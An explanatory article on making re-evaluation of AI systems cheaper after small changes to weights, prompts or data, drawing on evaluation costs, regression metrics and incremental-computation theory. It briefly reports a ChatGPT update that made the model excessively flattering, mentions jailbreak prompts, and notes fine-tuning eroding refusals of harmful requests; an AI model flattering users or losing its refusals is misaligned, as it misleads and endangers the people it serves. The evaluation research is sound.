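# Cheaper re-evaluation of AI systems after small changes to weights, data or deployment context

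## What does it mean to re-evaluate an AI system after a small change?

Re-evaluation means testing an AI system again after something about it has changed. Developers often change chatbots, coding assistants and similar systems after their first release by training them further, compressing them to run on cheaper hardware, or rewriting the instructions they receive before each conversation. Without checking, nobody can be sure that the old test results still apply. Repeating every test can cost as much as the first evaluation, even if the developer changed only one sentence of the instructions. Incremental evaluation is an attempt to reduce that cost by reusing the earlier results and rechecking only some of them.

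### The parts that change

A modern AI system is built around a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. There are often billions of weights, and training adjusts them gradually until the network's outputs fit the examples in the training data. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training that starts from finished weights and uses a smaller, more specialised set of examples. The deployment context is everything around the weights that shapes behaviour: the system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), the tools the model can use, the documents that a search step retrieves for it, the numerical precision of the arithmetic and the serving software. An update is any change to the weights or the deployment context.

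An email provider updates its spam filter's training data when it adds last month's reported spam and trains the filter again. A software firm fine-tunes a model that writes Python when it trains the model further on programs in several languages. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) compared code models before and after this kind of fine-tuning and found up to 12% more syntax errors. An update to the deployment context can be one line of text. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how Anthropic tried to make its coding assistant, Claude Code, less wordy by adding an instruction to the system prompt that capped the length of its messages. In combination with other prompt changes, the instruction made the assistant worse at coding, and Anthropic removed it after four days.

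### What an evaluation consists of, and what it costs

An evaluation is a pipeline in which the system runs on test items, a grader marks the outputs, someone combines the marks into a score, and the score leads to a verdict. The grader, which can be a person, a program or another model, decides whether each output passes.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for an August update to the models behind ChatGPT, provides an example. One test has 350 items, each a virology laboratory scenario followed by four to ten statements. The model gets credit for an item only if it selects all the true statements and no others. OpenAI compares the results of this test and three related ones with indicative thresholds. The larger of the two updated models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored above the threshold on three of the four tests. OpenAI decided to keep treating Sol as "High" capability in biology and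 chemistry, the class for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats, and to keep the matching safeguards.

Other verdicts in the same report needed more judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on simulated conversations about self-harm. Experiments with live traffic showed no increase in bad responses, so OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate the disparity.

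The runs are cheap for a multiple-choice test but expensive for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, reading files and running commands, with at least one model call per step. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a single pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues for an agent to repair, cost between $715 and $935 for three leading models. A pass over a related benchmark that includes images cost up to $2,270. A team tuning an agent pays for a pass after each change to the prompt, the surrounding software or the model. A development cycle may include dozens of passes, and thirty at $800 each would cost $24,000.

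Grading an evaluation can cost more than running it. In PaperBench, an agent has to replicate twenty machine-learning papers from scratch, with twelve hours of GPU time for each. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article that gathers published evaluation costs, puts the runs at about $8,000 with OpenAI's o1 model and the grading at $1,320 with a small model. Grading with o1 would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 in all, twice as much as the runs. These prices cover one attempt at each paper. Making eight attempts to get a more reliable figure would bring the cost of evaluating a single agent to more than $75,000, even with the cheaper grader.

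Expert time adds to the cost, and cheaper computing does little to reduce this part of it. OpenAI has outside specialists try its models on real tasks in their fields. For one October 2025 update, which changed how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, it worked with more than 170 mental health experts, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

Some methods save money on any evaluation, whether or not the system has an earlier version. Shi and colleagues trained a program on past runs of other agents to guess from an agent's first steps whether it will succeed. On SWE-bench Verified, this let them stop about 35% of runs early, with 95% of the guesses correct. The saving is roughly the same for a one-word prompt edit as for a new model, whereas incremental evaluation aims to save more when the change is smaller.

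### The re-evaluation problem

Let S be a system, E(S) the stored results of its evaluation and Δ an update, and write S + Δ for the updated system. The problem is then:

*Given S, E(S) and Δ, find E(S + Δ) for less than the cost of a full evaluation.*

A full evaluation runs and grades the whole test suite on S + Δ without using E(S). The total work of an incremental method includes deciding what to recheck, which is easy to overlook. Computing theory has formal measures that relate this total work to the size of the change.

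E(S) has to contain the result for each item, because an overall score such as 81% leaves almost nothing to reuse. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, evaluators mostly publish a single accuracy number, so the next team pays for the same runs again.

E(S) is also partly random, because the same system can produce different results when run twice on the same items. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how far a small decision-making model can be compressed before its decisions change, therefore measures a noise floor by rerunning the uncompressed model with other batch sizes and row orders and counting the answers that change. The noise can be large for agents. On one customer-service benchmark, performance can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the measure is consistent success over eight runs. So an incremental method can at best match a full evaluation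 to within the noise, and a change in results smaller than the noise is not evidence of a real difference.

The problem has two simple solutions. One is to rerun every evaluation. This gives E(S + Δ) by definition, but it takes the full amount of work each time, and updates come quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the report for an update of October 7, covers resistance to manipulation, health advice, factual errors, deception of users and many other topics. The next update to GPT-6 Luna followed 22 days later.

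One response to this pressure is to keep the rule but shrink the suite. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a compact, frozen set of important cases that runs automatically whenever the model version, prompt templates or retrieval ranking changes. But a compact set can miss damage. Anthropic's brevity instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing before users complained. Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. The company now runs a broad suite for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, which is close to running a full evaluation for a one-line edit.

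Even a broad suite misses problems that its items can't reveal. In the same period, a bug in Claude Code repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The bug got through code review, automated tests and internal use, and Anthropic took over a week to find the cause.

The other answer is to rerun nothing and let the old verdict stand, wherever no policy or law demands a new evaluation. This saves work, but the old verdict may no longer be right. The GPT-6 Luna update of October 29, 2026 was meant to make ChatGPT's free version briefer and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reported that the new version made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures. Its score on HealthBench, a set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2, and on the harder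 variant from 27.2 to 22.8. If OpenAI had carried over its October 7 results, it would have overstated the new version's performance on all of these measures.

If the developer does not check a changed system for problems, its users end up doing so. In April 2025, users noticed within days that an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, had made it excessively agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew the update (Engadget, *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*, 2025).

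### Flips, regressions and disagreement

A score can hide most of what an update changed. Here are an AI system's answers to an invented ten-item multiple-choice test, before and after an update.

| Item | Correct answer | Old version | New version | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | pass → pass |
| 2 | C | C | C | pass → pass |
| 3 | B | B | B | pass → pass |
| 4 | D | A | C | fail → fail |
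| 5 | A | A | A | pass → pass |
| 6 | D | D | D | pass → pass |
| 7 | B | B | D | pass → fail |
| 8 | C | C | C | pass → pass |
| 9 | A | C | A | fail → pass |
| 10 | B | B | B | pass → pass |

Both versions score 8 out of 10. A **flip** is a test item whose graded outcome differs between the versions. Items 7 and 9 are flips. A **regression** is a flip from pass to fail, and item 7 is the only one. The **disagreement rate** is the share of items on which the versions give different answers. Here it is 3 in 10, because it counts both flips and item 4, which went from one wrong answer to another. The change in score equals the number of gains (flips from fail to pass) minus the number of regressions, while the number of flips is their sum. The score therefore stays the same whenever gains and regressions are equal, however many flips there are.

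Researchers use these words differently. *Sirius-Tiamat* counts a flip whenever the model's top answer changes, which is disagreement in the sense above. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call a regression a "negative flip" and calculate the rate as a share of the items that the old version got right. In the table, that rate is 1 in 8, or 12.5%, whereas the share of all items is 10%. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) notes that "churn" means the disagreement that retraining causes.

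The cancellation in the table is artificial, but something like it happens in practice. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six ways of quantizing language models (storing their numbers with fewer bits). Over seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within 2% of the original, but with all but one of the methods many answers flipped, up to 13.6% of them. Gains and losses can balance because the model is typically close to undecided when it answers wrongly, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily than right ones. In one 70-billion-parameter model, 4-bit storage changed 5.0% of the correct answers and 13.2% of the incorrect ones. There were fewer incorrect answers to begin with, but enough of them changed to the right option to make up for the losses.

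Upgrades also cause regressions. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 gave a regression rate of 6.7% under one prompt, though moving back would have lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgements. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, 2026) found that tests aimed at particular areas of risk can expose regressions between model versions that overall metrics miss.

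### Three kinds of claim

How much a given amount of disagreement matters depends on what the evaluation has to support. Suppose an update changes the system's behaviour on 2% of inputs, and the grader gives identical answers the same grade.

If the claim is an **average score**, the score on those inputs can move by at most 2 percentage points. That is often too small for evaluators to detect. With 500 items and a true score of 80%, the standard error of a single measurement is about 1.8 points. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) looked at agents on seven benchmarks, ordered along the frontier of best accuracy for the price, and found that 27 of the 35 steps from one agent to the next were statistically unresolved. Comparing two versions item by item makes small changes easier to detect, because only flipped items can contribute to the difference. If 4% of 500 items flip, the standard error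 of the change in score is about 0.9 points, compared with about 2.5 if the versions were tested on separate sets of 500 items.

A **bound on a rare failure** is more fragile. Suppose the claim is that fewer than one conversation in 1,000 ends with dangerous instructions. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So 3,000 clean runs support the claim with 95% confidence. After an update that changes 2% of conversations, the old results alone cannot exclude a failure rate of 2.1%, or 21 times the bound, because all of the changed behaviour might be bad. That is very unlikely, but ruling it out requires checking the changed conversations, which would number about sixty among the 3,000 stored. Grading sixty conversations again takes little work, but finding them is hard because the obvious way is to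 run all 3,000 again.

The last kind of claim is a **property that holds for all inputs** in a stated region, for example that no change of less than 1% in the brightness of a certain photograph's pixels alters the label a network gives it. Tests on a sample can refute such a claim, but they can't establish it when the region is too large to check every input. That requires a certificate, which is a mathematical proof about the network, and a proof about the old weights does not by itself cover the new ones. Even if the disagreement rate on the test items is zero, a single bad input elsewhere in the region makes the claim false. A "worst-case" score is not a claim of this kind either. OpenAI reports one for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, but the attacks derive from the company's own red-teaming exercises, so the score doesn't cover attacks that nobody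 there thought of.

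## How does computing theory measure the cost of an update?

Computer scientists usually measure an algorithm by how its worst-case running time grows with the size of its input. This works well for a computation that starts from scratch, but badly for an incremental algorithm, which updates an existing answer after the input changes.

Suppose a delivery company stores the driving distance from its depot to each of a million addresses. If the city closes a side street, perhaps twelve distances change. If it closes the only bridge near the depot, almost all of them change, and any algorithm needs at least one step to write each new distance. So in the worst case, updating after one road closure takes about as many steps as computing every distance again, even with an algorithm that handles the side street almost instantly. Ramalingam and Reps note in *A Categorized Bibliography on Incremental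 Computation* that worst-case analysis often fails to distinguish an incremental algorithm from one that starts over, and can even lead to the false conclusion that starting over is optimal.

### Counting only what changed

The alternative that Ramalingam and Reps set out in *On the computational complexity of dynamic graphs problems* is to compare the cost with the amount of change:

*|CHANGED| = size of the change in the input + size of the change in the output.*

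An incremental algorithm is **bounded** if its running time depends only on |CHANGED|, not on the size of the whole input. A problem is bounded if some bounded algorithm solves it, and **unbounded** if none does. |CHANGED| is 13 for the side street, counting one road and twelve distances. A bounded algorithm does a similar amount of work for that closure whether the map covers a town or a continent. |CHANGED| is about a million for the bridge, so the algorithm may take correspondingly longer.

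The measure has to include the output because any algorithm must at least write down the results that changed, and nobody can tell from the closure alone how many will change. In the re-evaluation problem, the change in the input is Δ, and the change in the output is the difference between E(S) and E(S + Δ).

A bounded algorithm can still be slow. Ramalingam's doctoral thesis, *Bounded incremental computation*, covers the problem of keeping the value of every gate in a circuit correct while someone edits the circuit. The best possible worst-case time grows as 2 to the power of |CHANGED|. When |CHANGED| is 30, that is about a billion steps, whatever the size of the circuit. The algorithm still appeared to work well in Ramalingam's experiments. Because bounded algorithms can take exponential time, some later researchers use a stricter definition, in which the time must be a polynomial in |CHANGED|,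 such as its square.

### Why adding a link is easier than removing one

The shortest-path problem is bounded when all lengths are positive. Ramalingam's algorithms for several such problems take about |CHANGED| × log |CHANGED| steps. To see why, suppose each address stores its distance from the depot. A road into an address is on a shortest route if its length plus the distance stored at its other end equals the address's own distance. After a closure, the address keeps its distance as long as one such road remains. If none remains, the algorithm marks the address as affected and checks the places whose shortest routes ran through it. Distances always increase along a shortest route, so two places can't each depend on the other for their distance.

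Single-source reachability is the simpler problem of finding every place that can be reached from a given start. Fan, Hu and Tian (2017) report in *Incremental Graph Computations* that this problem is bounded when links are added and unbounded when they are removed. If an added link leads to a place that was already reachable, the output doesn't change. If it makes a new place reachable, the algorithm explores outward from there, and every place it reaches for the first time is a change in the output, so the work counts towards |CHANGED|.

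Suppose an update removes a link into a place v, leaving v with one incoming link, from w. If w can be reached from the start without passing through v, then v is still reachable and the output doesn't change. In that case |CHANGED| is 1, so a bounded algorithm would have to finish within a fixed number of steps. But w may have been reachable only through v. To find out, the algorithm has to trace links backwards from w, and the number of links it follows can grow with the size of the graph.

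Maintaining distances is the bounded problem, and maintaining reachability is not, because distances are a larger output. This is true even though distances look harder to maintain and anyone who has them also knows what is reachable. When a detour replaces a direct route, thousands of distances may change while reachability stays the same. An algorithm that updates those distances does work in proportion to the change in distances, but not to the change in reachability. The choice of output matters in the same way for AI evaluations. Almost any amount of rechecking looks excessive if an evaluator stores only a final verdict, which seldom changes, but the same rechecking may be proportionate if the evaluator stores a result for each item.

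These negative results apply only to *locally persistent* algorithms, which may store information at each node of a graph and follow links to its neighbours, but may not keep any global record from one change to the next. Such an algorithm starts at the changed link and chooses its path using only the information it has gathered since then. Ramalingam's thesis proves unboundedness for reachability in a similarly restricted model. An evaluator can keep a global record, such as a central index of which test items used which tool. So a proof that a problem is unbounded in this sense doesn't rule out a good incremental method that uses an index.

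### Localizable and relatively bounded problems

Fan and colleagues proved that several common graph queries are unbounded even when only one link changes. They proposed two weaker guarantees that practical algorithms can meet.

An incremental algorithm is **localizable** if its cost depends only on the size of the query and on the part of the graph within a certain number of steps of the change, where the query sets that number. In keyword search, for example, a query might ask for nodes from which a user can reach each of several keywords within two steps. Each node stores its distance to the nearest node with each keyword. When someone adds a link from v to w, the algorithm checks whether the link shortens any of v's distances, then checks the nodes that link to v, and so on. It stops once a distance would exceed two, because the new link can't affect anything farther away.

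Some queries have no such limit, because a single link can affect results any distance away. For these, Fan and colleagues compare an incremental algorithm with an established algorithm that computes the answer from scratch. The affected area is the difference between the data the established algorithm inspects on the old graph and on the new one. An incremental algorithm is **relatively bounded** if its running time is polynomial in the size of the change, the query and this affected area. This guarantee limits unnecessary work, but the amount saved depends on the size of the affected area.

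Fan and colleagues tested both kinds of algorithm on a knowledge graph with 40 million links, a social network with 69 million, and artificial graphs with up to 100 million. They added and removed random links in equal numbers.

| Query | Guarantee | Average speed-up when 10% of the graph changes | Incremental method stays ahead up to | Time for a 5% change, largest graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | localizable | 4.9 times | 30% changed | 28 s, against 197 s from scratch |
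| Paths that match a pattern of labels | relatively bounded | 6.2 times | 35% changed | 100 s, against 1,172 s |
| Groups of nodes that can all reach one another | relatively bounded | 2.9 times | 25% changed | 19 s, against 144 s |
| Copies of a small pattern | localizable | 3.7 times | 25% changed | 225 s, against 2,386 s |

Beyond those limits, rerunning the full algorithm is faster. It takes about the same time however much has changed, whereas the incremental algorithm takes longer with each additional changed link.

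The speedup also depended on the graph's structure. In the social network, a single group of mutually reachable nodes could take up as much as 77% of the graph, and removing links meant splitting that group. The incremental method for finding such groups was only 2.3 times faster there for a 5% change and 1.2 times faster for a 25% change. On the knowledge graph, it was 8 and 1.5 times faster.

Handling many changes together was on average 1.6 times faster than handling them one by one, because the grouped version corrects each stored value only once. A developer who makes several small updates in a week might get a similar speedup by re-evaluating only after the last one, but would not know which update caused a problem.

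Measured speed-ups like these are useful alongside the proofs. In 1993, Ramalingam and Reps observed that some algorithms with poor theoretical guarantees had performed satisfactorily in the few experiments then available.

### Recording a computation and replaying part of it

Designing an incremental algorithm by hand for each problem is slow. Self-adjusting computation, which Umut Acar and colleagues developed, is a general technique that makes an ordinary program respond to changes in its data. During the first run, the system records a **dependency graph**, which links each piece of data to the function calls that read it and each call to the results it produced. After a change, the system reruns the calls that read the changed data. If a call gives a different result, the system also reruns the calls that used that result. Otherwise, everything that depended on the result is still valid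 and the rerun stops there. The system also stores the results of past calls, so repeating a call with the same arguments takes almost no computation.

Similarly, when a cell in a spreadsheet changes, the spreadsheet recalculates only the formulas that depend on it, directly or through other formulas.

How much work the replay takes depends on how the programmer wrote the original program. A program that finds the lowest of 1,000 scores could go through the list from left to right and keep the lowest score so far, which makes a single chain of 999 comparisons. A change near the start of the list may then force a replay of nearly all of them. The program could instead compare the scores in pairs, then compare the winners, and so on, as in a knockout tournament. This also takes 999 comparisons, but they are spread over ten rounds, and a change to one score affects at most one comparison in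 each round, so the replay repeats at most ten.

### A worked example with 1,000 scores

An evaluator has 1,000 stored scores, one per test item, and reports their mean and minimum. Suppose the score on item 417 rises from 0.62 to 0.70. If the evaluator has kept the sum of the scores, correcting it takes two operations, subtracting 0.62 and adding 0.70. Dividing by 1,000 gives the new mean, which is 0.00008 higher. Updating the mean of a million scores would take the same work, so the update is bounded.

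The minimum can take more work to update. Suppose the lowest score is 0.05, on item 12. The change to item 417 takes one comparison to handle, because 0.70 is still above 0.05. But if item 12's score rises to 0.50, any item could now have the lowest score, and a program that has stored only the old minimum must check the other 999 scores.

A heap avoids this. It is a tree of values in which no value is larger than those directly below it, so the smallest is always at the top. When the top value rises, the program repeatedly swaps it with the smaller of the two values directly below it until the order is restored. A heap of 1,000 scores has ten levels, so the correction takes about ten steps. This method is not bounded, because the number of steps still depends on the number of scores, but the increase is too small for an evaluator to notice: a million scores take about 20 steps and a billion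 take about 30.

Combining scores therefore takes little computation, even for an awkward statistic like the minimum. The main expense is finding out which scores changed. At the prices that Shi and colleagues reported for SWE-bench Verified, $715 to $935 for 500 items, one new score costs between $1.43 and $1.87, while the arithmetic costs practically nothing. The theory of incremental computation assumes that the algorithm is told how the input changed, for example that item 417 went from 0.62 to 0.70. After an update to an AI system, the developer knows only which weights or which line of the prompt changed, not which scores did.

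### Lower bounds and the refutations of October 2026

A lower bound is a proof that no algorithm can solve a problem faster than a certain rate. For problems with changing data, strong lower bounds have been very hard to prove outright, so researchers have mostly proved conditional ones. These show that a fast method for the changing problem would also give a fast method for some famous problem that had resisted improvement for decades. Much of this work assumed one of three hypotheses:

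- **3SUM**: deciding whether any three of n numbers add up to zero takes about n² steps.
- **All-pairs shortest paths (APSP)**: finding the distance between every two of n places takes about n³ steps.
- **The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH)**: for logical formulas with n variables, no algorithm can in general decide whether some assignment makes the formula true much faster than by trying all 2ⁿ.

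New algorithms refuted all three in October 2026. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, solved 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and APSP in about n^2.9995, using an algorithm discovered by Anthropic's model Claude. Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic released algorithms for 3-SAT, a restricted version of the formula problem, whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential in n. Anthropic's came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Ko (2026), in *Unconditional Boolean Dynamic Lower Bounds from Disjointness*, points out that SETH is false if 3-SAT has an algorithm this fast.

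Other papers soon improved on the first of these results. *Thin matrix products up to D ≤ N^0.172* (Majdoddin, 2026) lowered the exponents to about 1.9945 and 2.9945. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gives a different algorithm for 3SUM and describes it in full in about five pages.

In practice the gain is negligible so far. For a billion numbers, n² and n^1.9992 differ by less than 2%, and the new algorithm's constant factors are large enough to outweigh that saving. But the algorithm does undermine lower bounds that rely on 3SUM being hard. Mihai Pătrașcu showed in 2010 that a sufficiently fast method for reachability in a changing graph would yield a fast algorithm for 3SUM. This was evidence against such a method, but it no longer is now that 3SUM has a faster algorithm. The result doesn't provide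 a fast method for reachability either, because it doesn't show that a fast algorithm for 3SUM would yield one.

Some results about language models lost support in the same way. Attention is the step in which a model computes, for each token (a word or piece of a word), a weighted average over other tokens. The standard method takes time proportional to the square of the text's length. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature*, by Gupta, Huang and colleagues, describes Alman and Song's earlier theorem that, for certain model dimensions, a substantially faster method exists only if the numbers involved are small. The fast method for small numbers still works, but the proof that no such method exists for large numbers assumed SETH, so that claim now needs another basis.

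#### What is proved without any hypothesis

Ko's own result relies on no unproved assumption. It counts memory reads and writes and ignores all other computation, so it also applies to ordinary computers. For directed reachability with n nodes, either some insertion of a link or the average query must take at least on the order of (log n / log log n)² memory accesses. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 21 for a million nodes and 56 for a trillion. By comparison, a bound that grew as the square root of n would give 1,000 and 1,000,000. Pătrașcu conjectured that the bound for the underlying problem grows as a power of n, but the conjecture remains open.

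Ko's bound holds even if links are only ever added, the case Fan and colleagues list as bounded. The two results are compatible because they measure running time differently. A bounded algorithm may take a million steps to process one new link if a million nodes become reachable. Ko's bound concerns the slowest single insertion when the algorithm only has to answer queries about individual nodes, not list all the reachable ones.

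The same bound applies to a problem related to the minimum example. A program keeps a table of numbers, each change adds 1 to every entry in a row or column, and the program must find the largest entry. A heap handles changes to single entries quickly, but here each change affects a whole row or column at once.

#### The online matrix-vector conjecture

With the older hypotheses gone, most of the remaining conditional bounds depend on the online matrix-vector conjecture, or OMv. It concerns an algorithm that receives an n × n table of zeros and ones, then n columns of zeros and ones, one at a time. The algorithm must multiply the table by each column before it sees the next. Monika Henzinger and colleagues conjectured in *Unifying and Strengthening Hardness for Dynamic Problems* (2015) that the whole task takes about n³ steps. Fast matrix multiplication would be much quicker if all the columns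 were available at the start, but under the conjecture, having to answer immediately removes this advantage.

Many bounds that had relied on 3SUM and other assumptions also follow from OMv, so a good number of those that lost their original support in October still hold if OMv is true. The conjecture is open. The algorithm in *Faster Online Matrix-Vector Multiplication* (Larsen and Williams, 2016) runs in less than n³ time, but the improvement is a factor that grows more slowly than any power of n, which the conjecture allows. Alman and Vassilevska Williams list OMv among the hypotheses that their results do not affect, and researchers still use it, as in *The Role of Semirings in Incremental View Maintenance* (2026), which studies how to keep stored answers to database queries up to date.

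There is some reason for caution about the hypothesis. In *Non-Boolean OMv*, Hu and Polak (2025) described it as less well studied and understood than the more popular hypotheses, which have since been disproved. But they also gave a reason to trust it more, by showing that it is equivalent to five variants that had looked like safer assumptions.

Even if OMv is true, it only describes the worst case. *The Structural Complexity of Matrix-Vector Multiplication* shows that, after preprocessing, each multiplication takes about n^(2−1/d) steps instead of n², where d is the table's VC-dimension. This is the largest number of columns in which the rows contain every possible combination of zeros and ones, and it is low for most real data. If n is 10,000 and d is 2, each multiplication takes about a million steps instead of a hundred million, ignoring logarithmic factors.

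#### Dynamic attention

In *Algorithm and Hardness for Dynamic Attention Maintenance in Large Language Models*, Van Den Brand, Song and Zhou (2024) applied this kind of analysis to attention, the part of a language model that computes weighted averages. A table of keys determines the weights, and a table of values holds what is averaged. In their problem, each update changes one entry in either table, and each query returns one entry of the result.

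Van Den Brand and colleagues' algorithm trades update speed against query speed through a parameter τ between 0 and 1. For small τ and a text of n tokens, an update takes about n^(2−τ) steps on average and a query takes at most about n^(1+τ). They also proved that no algorithm can do substantially better on both at once, assuming a "hinted" version of OMv in which the algorithm receives partial information about each column in advance.

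Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted the hinted conjectures for τ below 0.1204, and their argument covers the variant used for attention. The lower bound therefore needs a new hypothesis in that range, where queries are fastest and changes slowest. Majdoddin extended the refutation of two of the main hinted conjectures to τ below about 0.172, so the attention bound probably needs a new hypothesis up to that point too. The bound is still supported for larger τ.

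This problem is also much smaller than re-evaluating a model. It involves one attention step with one changed entry, but changing a single weight that produces the keys can change an entry for every token in the text.

None of these lower bounds rules out re-evaluation that uses little computation. They apply to exact answers in the worst case, and usually to questions that arrive one at a time. An evaluator often has the whole test suite in advance and can accept an estimate with a known margin of error.

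### How large is a change to an AI system?

Applying |CHANGED| to AI systems requires a way to measure the size of an update. A useful measure would be available before testing, work for every type of update, and be small only when the effect on behaviour is small. The table compares five candidate measures on three updates: a one-line edit to the system prompt, compression of a whole model to 4-bit numbers, and fine-tuning that makes a rank-8 change to one 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix.

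| Measure | Prompt edit | 4-bit compression | Rank-8 fine-tuning | Available before testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters altered | 0 | nearly all | up to 16.8 million | yes |
| Norm of the weight change | 0 | small for each weight | varies | yes |
| Rank of the weight change | 0 | usually the maximum | 8 | yes |
| Training examples added or removed | 0 | 0 | the number used for fine-tuning | yes |
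| Flips | unknown | unknown | unknown | no |

The **number of parameters altered** is the easiest measure to calculate, but it counts a tiny adjustment to a weight the same as a complete replacement. It is also zero for every change to the deployment context. Anthropic's instruction to be brief altered no parameters but lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. For prompts, a developer could count edited words instead, but adding one word, such as "never", can reverse an instruction's meaning.

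The **norm** is the length of the change as a vector, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each weight. It distinguishes small adjustments from large ones, but different weights can produce exactly the same behaviour. Suppose a network multiplies a positive number first by 2 and then by 3. Changing the two weights to 20 and 0.3 gives a norm of about 18, yet the output is still six times the input. Conversely, a change of 0.01 can flip an answer if the model was almost undecided.

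The **rank** of a change to a table of weights is the smallest number of products, each of one column and one row, that add up to the change. A rank-8 change to the table above may alter all 16.8 million weights, but 65,536 numbers describe it completely. Popular fine-tuning methods such as LoRA make low-rank changes like this.

Rank is the measure most directly linked to incremental computation. If an evaluator has stored the table's old output for some input, correcting that output takes about 65,536 multiplications instead of 16.8 million, a reduction of more than 99%. The reduction applies to only one step of the network, because the corrected output goes into the next layer, where the stored results no longer match their inputs.

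Counting **training examples** makes sense when the update is a change to the data. If an email provider adds 100 messages to a training set of ten million, the change is 0.001% of the data. But training adjusts the weights in a long series of steps, each building on the last. If the original run had 10,000 steps and the provider now has to remove one message that was first used in step 400, a dependency graph would mark the remaining 9,600 steps for replay. The size of the data change therefore doesn't indicate how much computation exact retraining would take.

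**Flips** directly measure the effect of any kind of update. In the theory's terms, they are part of the change in the output. They depend on the test suite, since the same update may flip no items in one suite and many in another. Evaluators have to re-evaluate the system to find flips, so they can't use flips to decide in advance how much to recheck.

The theory also assumes that the same input always gives the same output, so an evaluator has to account for noise between runs before using flips to measure an update.

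If the output is the set of flips, the work in a bounded incremental evaluation would depend on the size of the update and the number of flips, not on the size of the suite. If an update flips 4% of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified, an ideal method would rerun only those 20, which would cost about $29 to $37. A localizable evaluation would also need a rule for identifying, from the update alone, which items the update can affect. An AI system has locality in this sense if a small update affects only a small part of its behaviour and that part can be identified in advance.

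Relative boundedness is easier to achieve, but it is a weak guarantee for changes to weights. Every test item passes through the same network, so changing an early weight alters most of the later numbers at least slightly on nearly every item, and the affected area is almost the entire evaluation. A program that replayed every step whose inputs had changed would rerun nearly all 500 items to find the 20 that flipped.

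## Does a small change to weights or data have a small effect?

A language model computes in layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, called activations, for every token and turns it into a new list for the next layer. The last layer produces a probability for each possible next token. The layers always run in the same order, so an evaluator can work out exactly which stored activations go out of date when a weight changes.

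### How a change spreads through a network

Suppose a network has 80 layers and a developer changes only layer 60. For any input that the evaluator has already run, layers 1 to 59 produce the same activations as before. An evaluator who stored the output of layer 59 can start from there, which saves about 74% of the computation. If each token has 8,192 activations of two bytes each, the stored output takes only about 16 kilobytes per token, or 16 gigabytes for a test suite of a million tokens.

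The saving depends on where the change is, not how small it is. Changing one weight in layer 60 requires repeating as much work as replacing the whole layer, and changing one weight in layer 1 requires repeating all the work. The method isn't bounded either, because the remaining 26% of the work grows with the size of the suite. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every layer, so nothing can be reused.

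A low-rank change looks more promising at first, because correcting a matrix's stored output takes so little work. A rank-one change adds to a weight matrix W the product of one column u and one row vᵀ. For an input x, the new output is

*(W + uvᵀ)x = Wx + u(v·x).*

If the evaluator has stored Wx, they can correct it by computing the number v·x and adding that multiple of u. The correction lies along u for every input, and only its size varies.

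The next step usually breaks this simple structure. Networks pass the output of many matrices through a nonlinearity, a function that acts on each number separately. A common one replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the stored output is (1, −1, 0.5) for one input and (−2, 1, −0.2) for another, and the correction adds 0.5 to every number in both. After the nonlinearity, the first list has changed by (0.5, 0, 0.5) and the second by (0, 0.5, 0.3), so the two changes no longer share a direction. The next matrix mixes all the numbers into each of its outputs, so nearly every output changes. Correcting them takes about as much work as computing them again.

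A change spreads further when the model generates text, because the model picks one token at a time and adds each to its own input. If the new version picks a different token at position 40 of a 500-token answer, the remaining 460 tokens follow text that the evaluator has never stored, so even the unchanged layers have to process the answer from that point. If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of changing, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of staying the same, and a 20,000-token agent run has a chance of about 1 in 500 million.

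A mixture-of-experts model splits many of its layers into smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. A change to one expert can still affect many texts, because different tokens in a text can use different experts. If every token went to 8 of 128 experts at random, a 100-token text would have a 99.8% chance of using any given expert at least once.

A neural network has a dependency graph, but nearly every test depends on nearly every weight. Changing a weight may therefore change the numbers the network computes on nearly every test. Most of these changes might be too small to alter an answer, and checking whether they are requires experiments on behaviour.

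### Side effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can damage behaviour it was not meant to change. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on even a small amount of harmless data can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists later studies that found the same effect with LoRA, which trains far fewer weights than full fine-tuning.

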